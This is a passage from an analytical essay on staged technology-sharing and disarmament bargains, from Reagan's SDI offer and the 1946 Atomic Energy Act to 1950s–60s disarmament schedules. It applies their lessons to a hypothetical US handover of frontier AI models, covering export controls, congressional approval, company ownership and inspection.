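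The defence Reagan promised to share was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which grew out of a speech he gave in March 1983. The U.S. State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) describes it as a research programme to find out whether advanced defences could work, including lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets, many of them based in space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an obstacle to deploying them, because it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a small ground-based defence each. The limit was meant to keep both countries open to retaliation, so that neither would dare to attack.

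### How a shield could help an attacker

A missile shield can make a first strike safer for the side that has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 6,000 missile warheads and the United States has a shield that can stop 500. Against an all-out Soviet attack the shield is almost useless, because 5,500 warheads get through. But if the United States attacks first and destroys 90 percent of the Soviet warheads on the ground, only 600 remain to retaliate, and 100 get through. If a treaty has already halved the Soviet force to 3,000, the same attack leaves 300, and the shield can stop them all.

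A mediocre shield is therefore worth more to an attacker than to a defender, and deep cuts in missiles make it even more valuable. The order of steps mattered because if both sides cut their missiles while one was preparing a shield, the other might lose its ability to retaliate partway through. Reagan answered that the danger would end once neither side had any missiles. That was largely true of the end of the process, but Gorbachev was worried about the years before it.

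### What Reagan offered

Reagan offered to share SDI when he met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev didn't find the offer credible and suspected that the United States wanted a first-strike advantage.

Reagan took the suspicion seriously. In guidance to his advisers in June 1986, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, he wrote that the Soviets "genuinely believe" the United States was seeking such an advantage. He proposed the following order:

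1. Both sides continue their research.
2. When one side is ready to test a defence, it invites the other to watch.
3. Neither side deploys anything until they have agreed to reduce ballistic missiles, and they then deploy defences in step with the reductions.
4. Once the tests have shown that a system works, its owner shares it with the other side, and eventually with "all responsible nations".

His letter to Gorbachev of 25 July was more cautious. Reagan described its terms in a September speech to the United Nations (Reagan Library, 1986). If the two sides agreed on radical cuts in offensive weapons, both would limit themselves through 1991 to the research and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted. A side that then wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks on the plan failed, either side could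 deploy with six months' notice.

The letter thus committed the United States only to propose a plan for sharing. An American government could have made an offer that Moscow was bound to refuse, waited, and deployed the shield alone from about the middle of 1994. The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Says Stalemate Could Break* pointed out at the time that the offer would not prevent unilateral deployment. In his reply, which the National Security Archive holds, Gorbachev called the plan "a bypass route to securing military superiority".

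### Ten years in the laboratory

The two leaders met again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to a much bigger deal. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250* sets out an American and a Soviet text from the last day. The table compares the July letter with the two sides' final positions.

| | Reagan's letter, July 1986 | American position, Reykjavik | Soviet position, Reykjavik |
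| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits, through 1991 | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits, for ten years | Space-based parts only in laboratories, for ten years |
| Offensive weapons | Radical cuts; a plan to eliminate ballistic missiles if either side wants to deploy | Both sides halve strategic arms by the end of 1991 and eliminate ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 | Both sides halve strategic arms by the end of 1991 and eliminate them by the end of 1996 |
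| Deploying a defence | Possible without agreement after two years of talks and six months' notice | Possible after ten years, unless the two sides agree otherwise | The two sides negotiate after ten years |
| Sharing | A duty to propose a plan | A spoken promise; nothing in the final text | Nothing |

The American position had improved from Moscow's point of view, because neither side could deploy a shield until the missiles were gone. Reagan also said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, which seemed to settle a disagreement over bombers. But on the first afternoon he had offered a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence, and the text he read out on the last afternoon no longer included that commitment. It only allowed either side to deploy defences after ten years, though Reagan did say that the Soviet Union could have the system if it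 wanted it.

The meeting broke down over whether to confine SDI testing to the laboratory. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban testing in space. Otherwise, he argued, the Soviet Union would be giving up its missiles while the United States developed a system that could destroy any that remained. Reagan replied that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that his conservative critics were already "kicking his brains out". He also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, so he too had reason to doubt a written promise.

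Reagan might have given up very little by accepting the laboratory rule. An unsigned memorandum of 14 July 1986, in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron July 1986 (3)*, estimated how soon each part of SDI could be ready. Interceptors with nuclear warheads might protect missile silos and other hardened military targets within ten years. A credible defence of wider areas would take at least twenty. All the beam weapons needed to improve by a factor of roughly a million, and launching a typical system would cost $150 billion to $300 billion. The memorandum concluded that SDI could stay within the ABM Treaty for at least ten years without harm. Three months later Reagan told Gorbachev that ten years would not be necessary because progress was so good.

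Gorbachev's rule was stricter than the treaty limits the memorandum considered, and would have stopped some tests that the memorandum assumed engineers could carry out. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, has nevertheless argued that the rule would have had little effect on research at such an early stage. If so, Gorbachev was also giving up a lot to stop something remote. He had said the day before that SDI was not a military concern for the Soviet Union at present, and that he mainly needed to be able to justify the cuts to his people and allies.

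### Oil rigs and milk factories

Gorbachev gave his bluntest answer on sharing at the end of the first afternoon. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he told Reagan that the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution", and that it would not happen. Reagan said he would abandon the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

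The export controls of the time mostly support Gorbachev. The Western allies had run a joint embargo on militarily useful goods since 1950 and kept it through the détente of the 1970s. A 1974 presidential directive barred the sale of the most powerful computers to Communist countries, and the embargo also covered advanced computer-controlled machine tools. Washington began requiring licences for oil and gas equipment in 1978, stopped issuing them for most of 1982 after the Polish government imposed martial law, and lifted the controls only in early 1987. Milk factories were the weakest of his three examples, since the embargo was not aimed at food processing.

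But a country that refuses to sell drilling equipment might still share a shield if it had a special reason to. Reagan gave one the next morning, according to another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said the United States would share "out of our own self-interest", because a defence that everyone had would threaten no one. This gives the United States a good reason to share while it still fears Soviet missiles. The reason would weaken once the United States had a working shield and the Soviet Union had given up its missiles, which is the usual commitment problem.

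### What Reagan's officials thought he had promised

American officials had been trying to work out what sharing might mean since December 1985, when George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, suggested that the two countries jointly control the defences in space. A study by several government agencies rejected the idea. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, reported the result to Reagan in July 1986. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, he explained that joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly disable the system or learn enough about it to develop countermeasures.

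Poindexter's staff kept looking for a better method, but the criteria were hard to meet together. Any scheme had to show convincingly that the United States was not seeking superiority. It also had to be invulnerable to countermeasures and consistent with American policy on technology transfer. The last condition subjected sharing to the kind of restrictions Gorbachev complained about three months later.

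George Shultz, the secretary of state, interpreted the promise more narrowly. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from February 1987, record him reminding his colleagues that the offer was to share the benefits of SDI, "not the technology". He thought a world without ballistic missiles would clearly benefit everybody. On this reading, the United States could have kept its promise without handing over any components. At the same meeting, Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, said the idea of sharing "has always scared the pants off some".

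### Did Reagan mean it?

The best evidence that Reagan was sincere is that he made the same proposal in private, where it had no propaganda value. Weinberger, who opposed concessions on SDI, wrote the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986) after a White House meeting on 6 June. He noted that Reagan wanted to invite the Soviets to watch the tests, and to make the defence available to them and to the world once it worked. Reagan's staff treated this as an instruction. The U.S. State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council* include "figure out a way to share" among the government's tasks, because the president had said he wanted to.

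Sharing missile defence also fitted Reagan's beliefs about nuclear weapons. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* argues that Reagan saw no conflict between building SDI and abolishing the weapons it was meant to stop. At Reykjavik he compared the shield to the gas masks that people kept after countries had outlawed poison gas. He wanted it as insurance against cheats and madmen, and it would serve that purpose just as well if the other side had it too.

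But Reagan was more committed to building the shield than to sharing it. In February 1987 he suggested an international SDI, with a group of countries monitoring the American work. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement, Reagan answered, "Hell no! We would press forward."

Reagan also tried to reassure Gorbachev by reminding him that the United States had offered to put its atomic bombs under international control when no other country had any. This was a poor precedent to choose, because Moscow had seen that offer as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

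### Why sincerity was not enough

Even if Gorbachev had been sure that Reagan was sincere, he would still have had three good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union would ever get a working missile defence.

One reason to doubt Reagan's promise was that the technology did not exist. In 1946 American officials could at least list the plants and stockpiles they might hand over. Nobody in 1986 could write a treaty that specified which lasers or interceptors the United States would deliver, how many, or when. A vague duty is also easy to evade, since a later government could say the system was not ready, or that the one it was deploying was not the one it had promised.

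Reagan would also have left office long before the promise came due. If a wide defence was twenty years away, there would be five more presidential elections before anyone could share it. Soviet officials weren't even sure that he controlled his current government. Anatoly Dobrynin, for many years the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told an American diplomat in July 1986 that Moscow had "real doubts" whether the president wanted to discipline his own ranks. When Reagan's advisers discussed how to bind later presidents, they were thinking of preserving the programme rather than sharing it. Shultz wanted an arms agreement that would "lock in SDI", so that a successor could not cancel it.

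Poindexter's worry about countermeasures would have remained even if Reagan's successor had been willing to keep the promise and the system had been finished. Anyone who knows how a shield tells warheads from decoys has a good idea how to fool it. The United States could have supplied sealed equipment and kept the design secret, but then the Soviet Union would have had to trust that the Americans could not switch it off. A binding treaty might have made it harder for a later president to refuse to share the shield, but that president would still have had a reason to refuse, because sharing it could ruin it.

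### The talks with Yeltsin

The idea revived after the Soviet Union broke up. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, proposed that Russia and the United States build a global defence together, using both countries' technology. In June he and President George H. W. Bush agreed to explore a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks. Their negotiators, Dennis Ross and Georgy Mamedov, discussed a shared early-warning centre, joint work on technology and possible changes to the ABM Treaty.

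This offer was easier to believe than Reagan's. Both countries already had radars and satellites that could detect missile launches, so they could have started exchanging warnings without waiting for a shield. Russia was also no longer an avowed enemy, and it was offering technology of its own.

The talks lapsed anyway, mainly because Bush lost the election that November. President Bill Clinton's administration did not take up the joint system, preferring to preserve the ABM Treaty and concentrate on defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty remained in force until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it to build a national missile defence.

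## What do a leader's own law and politics let it hand over?

Congress was making it illegal to share most atomic technology while Baruch was offering to share it at the United Nations. Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act put into domestic law the American position that controls must come before sharing, and it made Congress the judge of whether the controls worked.

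### How Congress put controls first

Section 10 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the exchange of information with other nations about the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against its destructive use were in place. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so either house could block the exchange by not voting, even if the inspectors were satisfied. The UN delegates never agreed who should certify each stage, but Congress had already claimed that role for the exchange of industrial information. The Act's test was milder than the one in Truman's July letter to Baruch, which required that other countries be unable to arm.

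The rules on weapons were harsher. The Act defined "restricted data" to cover bomb design, the production of nuclear explosive material and the use of that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to twenty years in prison, and anyone who did so to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or execution. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bomb project, could not supply nuclear material to any foreign government.

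Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to give the UN negotiators some theoretical information at the start. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission could release restricted data only by deciding that it was safe to publish. Otherwise, to share it, the president needed a Senate-approved treaty or an agreement approved by Congress, either of which would override the Act under section 8. The Act therefore didn't forbid the Baruch Plan, but it ruled out most private disclosures as a gesture of good faith during the talks.

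Senators had resisted early disclosure since late 1945. Before leaving for Moscow that December, Byrnes told a group of them that he meant to propose exchanges of scientists and scientific information. They objected that this might give away secrets before any safeguards existed. On 14 December they took the complaint to Truman, who had Acheson cable Byrnes about it. Two weeks later, Vandenberg demanded clarification about stages.

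Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which became the Act, was originally quite liberal about scientific research. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, conservatives toughened it and changed the title of section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February 1946, while the bill was in committee.

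### What the Act did to Britain

British scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on it, and in 1944 they agreed to keep cooperating after the war, for military and commercial purposes, until both sides decided to stop. The Senate had not seen either agreement. The Act made no exception for allies, so it cut Britain off. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

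That year McMahon told Churchill, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." That gives Congress too much credit. When Vandenberg learned in 1947 that the 1943 agreement also gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, he was appalled and wanted it cancelled, and Britain gave up the veto the following January. In April 1946, before the Act passed, Truman had also refused a British request for help with an atomic plant. An American government that wanted to keep cooperating might have found a way. But if the agreement had been ratified, Congress would have had to break it openly to pass the Act, whereas in 1946 most members did not know it existed.

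Congress never declared that safeguards existed, but it still relaxed the Act in steps. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the United States share some restricted data with other nations if the president approved. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* extended this to cooperation on peaceful uses and let allies receive some military information, such as what they needed for planning and training, but kept bomb design secret. A 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share bomb design with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain.

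So Britain regained access to the information by building the nuclear weapons the Act was meant to keep it from building. The condition in section 10 delayed sharing for years without bringing safeguards any closer, and Congress dropped it for allies once the Soviet threat made sharing look useful. This history gives a follower little reason to think that meeting an American condition is the quickest way to get American technology.

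### Who would have to approve an AI handover?

An American president could submit an AI agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. A president could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement through ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for an interim agreement limiting missiles. This requires only a majority in each house, although in practice most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate.

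A president can also make an executive agreement without any vote, but it cannot repeal a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. A Cold War law requires a treaty or legislation for any deal that would oblige the United States to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". It is unclear whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament. The argument that it does gets stronger the closer the model is to being a decisive capability, so a president would have the least freedom to act alone on the deals that mattered most.

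Approval can also be slow, and some treaties never get it. The Senate took more than eight months to approve the New START nuclear treaty of 2010, even though it limited weapons that Washington and Moscow had been counting for decades. A follower three to eight months behind in AI could match the models on offer before the Senate voted to share them. The Senate never voted on the 1979 SALT II treaty on strategic arms, and in 1999 it rejected a ban on nuclear tests.

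### Stopping a transfer is easier than promising one

Export controls need no new vote, because Congress has already given the Commerce Department broad power over sensitive technology. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration used that power to issue a rule that added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the control list and capped exports of AI chips country by country. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the law firm Gibson Dunn said companies should start planning for the rule because enough of it was likely to survive.

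That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The rule had lasted four months, and Congress had never voted on it. An administration could just as easily withdraw a promise to China that rested on an export rule.

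Without the rule, an American company could generally send its weights abroad, subject to restrictions on some destinations and military users. In 1946, by contrast, sharing atomic information was a crime unless the government had approved it.

The government then showed how quickly it could restrict foreign access. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards against misuse, but Anthropic considered the problem minor. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June.

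Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it is doubtful that it could use one to restrict access to a model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer, not the weights or the source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules already exempt the compiled version of a program that users run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, and the essay argues that it is hard to see why access to a model should be different. A lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before the restriction ended, raised the same objection.

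The argument matters less for a handover, because the law fits weights much better than access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit, since they are the technology itself. So if Washington agreed to deposit weights with an international body, a later administration would have a fairly solid legal basis for halting further deposits. The same rules could restrict inspection. If a Chinese inspector read controlled weights in a California data center, that would legally count as an export to China. The sealed computers that inspectors might use to check AI work would help, because they report only whether a job passed.

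A formal licensing law could at least show other countries what the United States was allowed to share, which the present arrangement does not. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

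The administration finished the review framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell, among other things, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An American negotiator who promised to share models would be relying on rules that the other side could not read.

### The models belong to companies

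In 1946 the government owned nearly everything it was offering. Companies such as DuPont had built and run atomic plants for it under contract, and the Act moved the plants and bombs from the army's bomb project to the AEC. Congress also took over what little was in private hands. The Act made the AEC the owner of all nuclear explosive material and cancelled patents useful only for weapons or for making that material. The owners were entitled to "just compensation".

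A president could not do the same to AI companies by executive order. During the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. If Congress authorized taking model weights, the Constitution would require the government to pay for them.

Paying a company only for a copy of its model might not be much cheaper than paying for the model itself. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that their value lies in the owner's right to exclude others. A company that had to give its weights to a Chinese competitor would still have its model, but would lose the exclusivity that let it charge for access. So while handing over a copy is a mild concession for the state because the leader keeps the original, the company may come close to losing the asset.

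Limits on training would probably cost taxpayers less than a handover, because courts are more reluctant to order compensation when the government restricts how owners use their property than when it takes it. This gives Washington a financial reason to prefer limits, regardless of what China wants.

Companies might also give up control voluntarily. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous. But accepting a veto over releases is much easier for a company than giving its models away.

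The leader would also have to stop its own companies from publishing models as capable as those it had put under international control, and free speech law may make this difficult. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include protections for speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A court that suspended a ban for even a day could do permanent damage, because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

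The nearest precedent for opening private industry to inspectors is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in January 1993. The Senate consented in April 1997, and Congress passed the law that let international inspectors into private chemical plants in October 1998. The process took almost six years, for an industry whose products change far more slowly than AI. Under the law, the government needs a warrant if a company refuses entry, and companies can seek compensation if inspectors leak their secrets. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Private ownership therefore doesn't make inspection impossible, but a legislature may add an exception large enough to worry the other side.

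The table sets out who could deliver each concession, as the law appeared to stand in late 2026.

| Concession | What the president could probably do alone | What would need Congress or the companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell the follower more chips | Relax the export rules | A seller, and new law if Congress has itself restricted the sales |
| Give it access to running models | Leave access open | A guarantee that a later president would not close it |
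| Hand over a copy of the weights | Permit a willing company to send them | Power to compel an unwilling company, and money to pay it |
| Admit foreign inspectors | License them to see controlled technology | A right to enter data centers without the owner's consent |
| Limit training | Ask companies to agree | A binding limit |

### China's rules

The follower also has its own laws. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, even though public consultation would run until 15 November.

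China's draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. In June Washington had done nearly the opposite, restricting use of models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Companies in China, the follower, could therefore keep publishing the kind of weights that American companies mostly keep private.

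China's proposed export bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These are the systems an American government would most want inspectors to examine. In a negotiation, China could cite the ban as a reason to keep inspectors out, just as Washington could cite its own export rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country.

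But the two legal systems constrain their governments very differently. Two Chinese ministries wrote the catalog and can rewrite it. China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so it is very unlikely to reject one that the leadership wants. Chinese negotiators can therefore be more confident than American ones when they promise that their country will approve a deal. But Chinese ratification gives the United States little extra assurance, because no independent legislature or court would stop the leadership from changing its mind.

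### Does a legislature make the offer more or less believable?

Before ratification, the need for Congress's approval makes the offer less believable. In the earlier payoff example, the follower would go first only if it thought the leader was at least 40 percent likely to finish. Suppose it sees a 70 percent chance that the president will want to finish, but only a 50 percent chance that Congress will then agree. The chance of completion is 35 percent, so the follower refuses, even though it trusts the president. If Congress approves before the follower gives anything up, the chance rises to 70 percent and the follower can accept.

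Congress should therefore vote before either side gives anything up, and the vote should cover the whole sequence. If Congress had to approve each stage separately, the follower would face the same doubt every time, and by the later stages it would already have opened its sites. Congress would dislike voting years in advance to hand over technology that does not yet exist. It might agree more readily if the law set out in detail what the follower had to do first. That would also give the follower the timetable that Moscow never got.

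A ratified treaty is harder to reverse than a president's word, but presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump did in 2019 with the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. A statute is harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal one. In 2023 Congress passed a statute that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested whether Congress has that power.

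The default set by the statute also matters. Section 10 of the 1946 Act made secrecy the default, so sharing required Congress to act. Section 7 set the opposite default for domestic industry. The AEC had to report a new use of atomic energy to Congress and wait 90 days while Congress was in session, and could then issue licences unless Congress had passed a law against it. An AI agreement could use the Section 7 rule. Once an agreed body had certified that the follower had completed its stage, the leader's next transfer would go ahead after a fixed period unless Congress stopped it.

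Congress could also set aside the companies' compensation at the start, so that a later Congress could not quietly end the deal by refusing to pay. A later Congress could still repeal the law or take the money back, but that would require both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house if the president objected. By contrast, a single letter from the Commerce Department cut off two models in June 2026.

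## Can both sides give up capability in balanced steps?

Two sides that each refuse to go first could take turns, giving up a small part of what they have at each stage. Between 1954 and 1963, the nuclear powers tried to write such a schedule. They agreed on the principle in 1961 but never on what made a step balanced.

### Trading armies for bombs

By 1954 both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, but the United States had many more and the Soviet Union still had the larger army. On 11 June Britain and France proposed a schedule that would reduce both advantages. The British minister Selwyn Lloyd told Parliament that inspectors would take up their positions first (Hansard, 1954). Countries would then make half of their agreed cuts in conventional (non-nuclear) forces and stop making nuclear weapons. In the last phase they would make the other half and eliminate nuclear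 weapons. The inspectorate would control the timing.

The Soviet delegate refused to discuss details until the West accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on using nuclear weapons. Moscow dropped that demand in September 1954. In April 1955 Britain and France offered to start eliminating nuclear weapons after three-quarters of the conventional cuts, instead of after all of them. Moscow accepted this on 10 May, along with the Western ceilings on the great powers' armies and a single inspectorate whose powers would grow as disarmament went on (Hansard, 1955). The French delegate, Jules Moch, said that it looked "too good to be true" (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*).

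In its proposal, Moscow now also admitted that a country could hide nuclear weapons where no inspector would find them. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said it was possible "to have controllers, but not to exert control". If he was right, the last phase would require the United States to destroy all its bombs while the Soviet Union might secretly keep some.

In September 1955 the American delegate placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position his government had taken before that summer's Geneva summit, and called for more research on inspection. This was technically reasonable. Lloyd had already told Parliament that a ban had become much harder to enforce than it would have been under the Baruch Plan in 1946. But the United States withdrew its support for the Western schedule just after the Soviet Union had accepted the core of it. By 1956 Moscow had dropped nuclear disarmament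 from its own programme, as a Western delegate complained in the United Nations (1956) record.

### No advantage at any stage

The two governments tried again in the summer of 1961, through John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. Zorin and Stevenson, their countries' UN ambassadors, sent the resulting *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) to the General Assembly, and it became known as the McCloy–Zorin principles. Disarmament would follow an agreed sequence, with a time limit for each stage. A new stage would begin only after a decision that states had carried out the last one, that inspectors had verified it, and that any new inspection arrangements were ready. No state could "gain military advantage" at any stage.

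Washington conceded time limits, and Moscow gave up its demand that each stage follow the last automatically. But these concessions can conflict. If the time limit for a stage expires and one side denies that the other has completed it, the principles do not settle whether the next stage begins.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, Zorin accepted all of the American draft except one sentence, which would have let inspectors check that the weapons a state kept stayed within the agreed level. This was a large omission, because inspectors who watch a country destroy 300 missiles cannot tell whether it has 700 left or 2,000. Moscow replied that inspecting weapons before their destruction was espionage. *Arms Inspection*, a study from November 1962, reduces the two positions to the slogans "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no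 more disarmament than there is control".

Propaganda also played a part. Moscow had just resumed atmospheric nuclear tests, and an American instruction quoted in the notes to the telegram described the Soviets as in a "highly vulnerable propaganda position". It advised against unnecessary concessions to get the principles agreed.

### What counts as balanced?

In the spring of 1962 both governments turned the principles into draft treaties. The American draft, published in the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), would have cut every major type of armament by the same percentage. The Soviet draft would have removed whole categories of weapons, beginning with everything that could deliver a nuclear bomb.

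| | American draft, April 1962 | Soviet draft, March 1962 | Soviet position by September 1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage one | 30% of each major type of armament, in three yearly steps | All vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons; all foreign bases | The same, except for a small agreed number of American and Soviet missiles |
| Stage two | Half of the remaining armaments | All nuclear weapons | All nuclear weapons except the warheads on those missiles |
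| Stage three | Everything except arms for keeping internal order | All other armed forces and armaments | The same, plus the last missiles and warheads |
| Time allowed | Three years, three years, then a period to be agreed | Four years | At least five years |
| Inspection of weapons not yet due for destruction | In a growing number of zones | None | The last missiles and warheads, from the start of stage two |

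Equal percentage cuts keep the leader ahead, even if they sound fair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 1,000 missiles and the follower has 200, and that a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of the follower's, leaving it 20 to retaliate with. If both sides cut by 30 percent and then halve what remains, the leader has 350 missiles and the follower has 70, of which only seven would survive an attack. The leader could say that nobody had gained an advantage because the ratio is still five to one, but seven missiles are a much weaker deterrent than 20.

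The Soviet order had the opposite bias. The United States and its allies relied on bombers, missiles and overseas bases to deter the Soviet army, and they would have lost all of these in the first stage. Gromyko told the General Assembly in September 1962 that nuclear weapons would by then lie "like worthless stuff, in depots". The Soviet draft would also have cut armies in that stage, but not to zero.

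The American draft did answer one complaint from 1946 by including dates. The United States would have cut a tenth of each type of armament every year for three years. In the first part of each year, both sides would have put the weapons due for destruction in internationally supervised depots, and in the second part they would have destroyed them, so neither would have had to destroy anything before the other's weapons were also in a depot. A country that built a new weapon would have had to destroy an extra old one, so that its total still fell on schedule.

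But only the first stage had firm dates. The second would not begin until every militarily significant state had joined the treaty. China had no seat at the talks, and France refused to take its seat. The draft also left the method of eliminating nuclear stockpiles for later study. A Soviet planner could reasonably have expected the process to stop after three years with 70 percent of American armaments still in place.

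### Gromyko's umbrella

Western negotiators worried that a country might hide a few missiles and then threaten everyone who had disarmed. To address this, Gromyko proposed in the same 1962 speech that the United States and the Soviet Union alone keep a strictly limited number of intercontinental missiles for a fixed time, along with anti-aircraft and anti-missile missiles. The proposal became known as the nuclear umbrella.

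A small hidden force matters much less if the other side openly keeps some missiles. Ten hidden missiles would give a cheat a monopoly if the other side had destroyed all of its own, but would make little difference if both sides still had 50. The umbrella would also have ended the American lead early, provided that both sides kept the same number of missiles.

At first the Soviet Union wanted to keep these missiles only until the end of stage two. A year later, in another speech to the Assembly, it agreed to keep them until the end of stage three, and to put them and their warheads under control from the start of stage two. It was now willing to let inspectors monitor at least some of the weapons it kept, which Zorin had refused to allow in 1961.

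But Clemens and Griffiths report that the Soviet delegate would not discuss details until the West had accepted the idea. The most important detail was how many missiles each side would keep. Ten might not survive a surprise attack, while several hundred would leave both countries as full nuclear powers. The umbrella also only postponed the hardest step, because at the end of stage three each side would still have had to destroy its last missiles without being certain that the other had none hidden.

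### Opening a country one zone at a time

Nobody can confirm a 30 percent cut without knowing the starting total, so equal percentage cuts required inspectors to count the weapons a country was keeping. Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, suggested a way to limit how much this would reveal. In the version that The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* reported in March 1961, each country would divide its weapons equally among ten territories, and the other country would choose one territory for complete disarmament under full inspection. A country that had given up a tenth of its weapons would therefore have opened about a tenth of its land. Each country would have good reason to divide its weapons evenly, because it would not know which territory its rival would choose.

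The American draft of 1962 suggested a variation in which a country would declare how many weapons it had in each zone, but not where they were. Once other countries had chosen a zone, the country would reveal the exact locations there, and inspectors would check them from the air and on the ground. The zone would then stay open to inspection. Inspectors would reach the whole country only by the end of stage three.

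Even a small sample is useful because the country being inspected doesn't choose the zones. Suppose a country has 30 zones and inspectors open nine at random. If the country has hidden weapons in one zone, the inspectors have a 30 percent chance of opening it. If it has hidden weapons in three zones, they have a 67 percent chance of opening at least one of them.

Gromyko complained that the plan would turn countries into a chessboard and collect information only an aggressor could want. His objection is stronger against the American version than against Sohn's. Sohn's inspectors would have entered a territory that was about to lose all its weapons, so few military targets would have remained there. Under the American draft, a zone would have kept most of its weapons after the first inspection, and the other side would have known where they were.

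### Two schedules that governments completed

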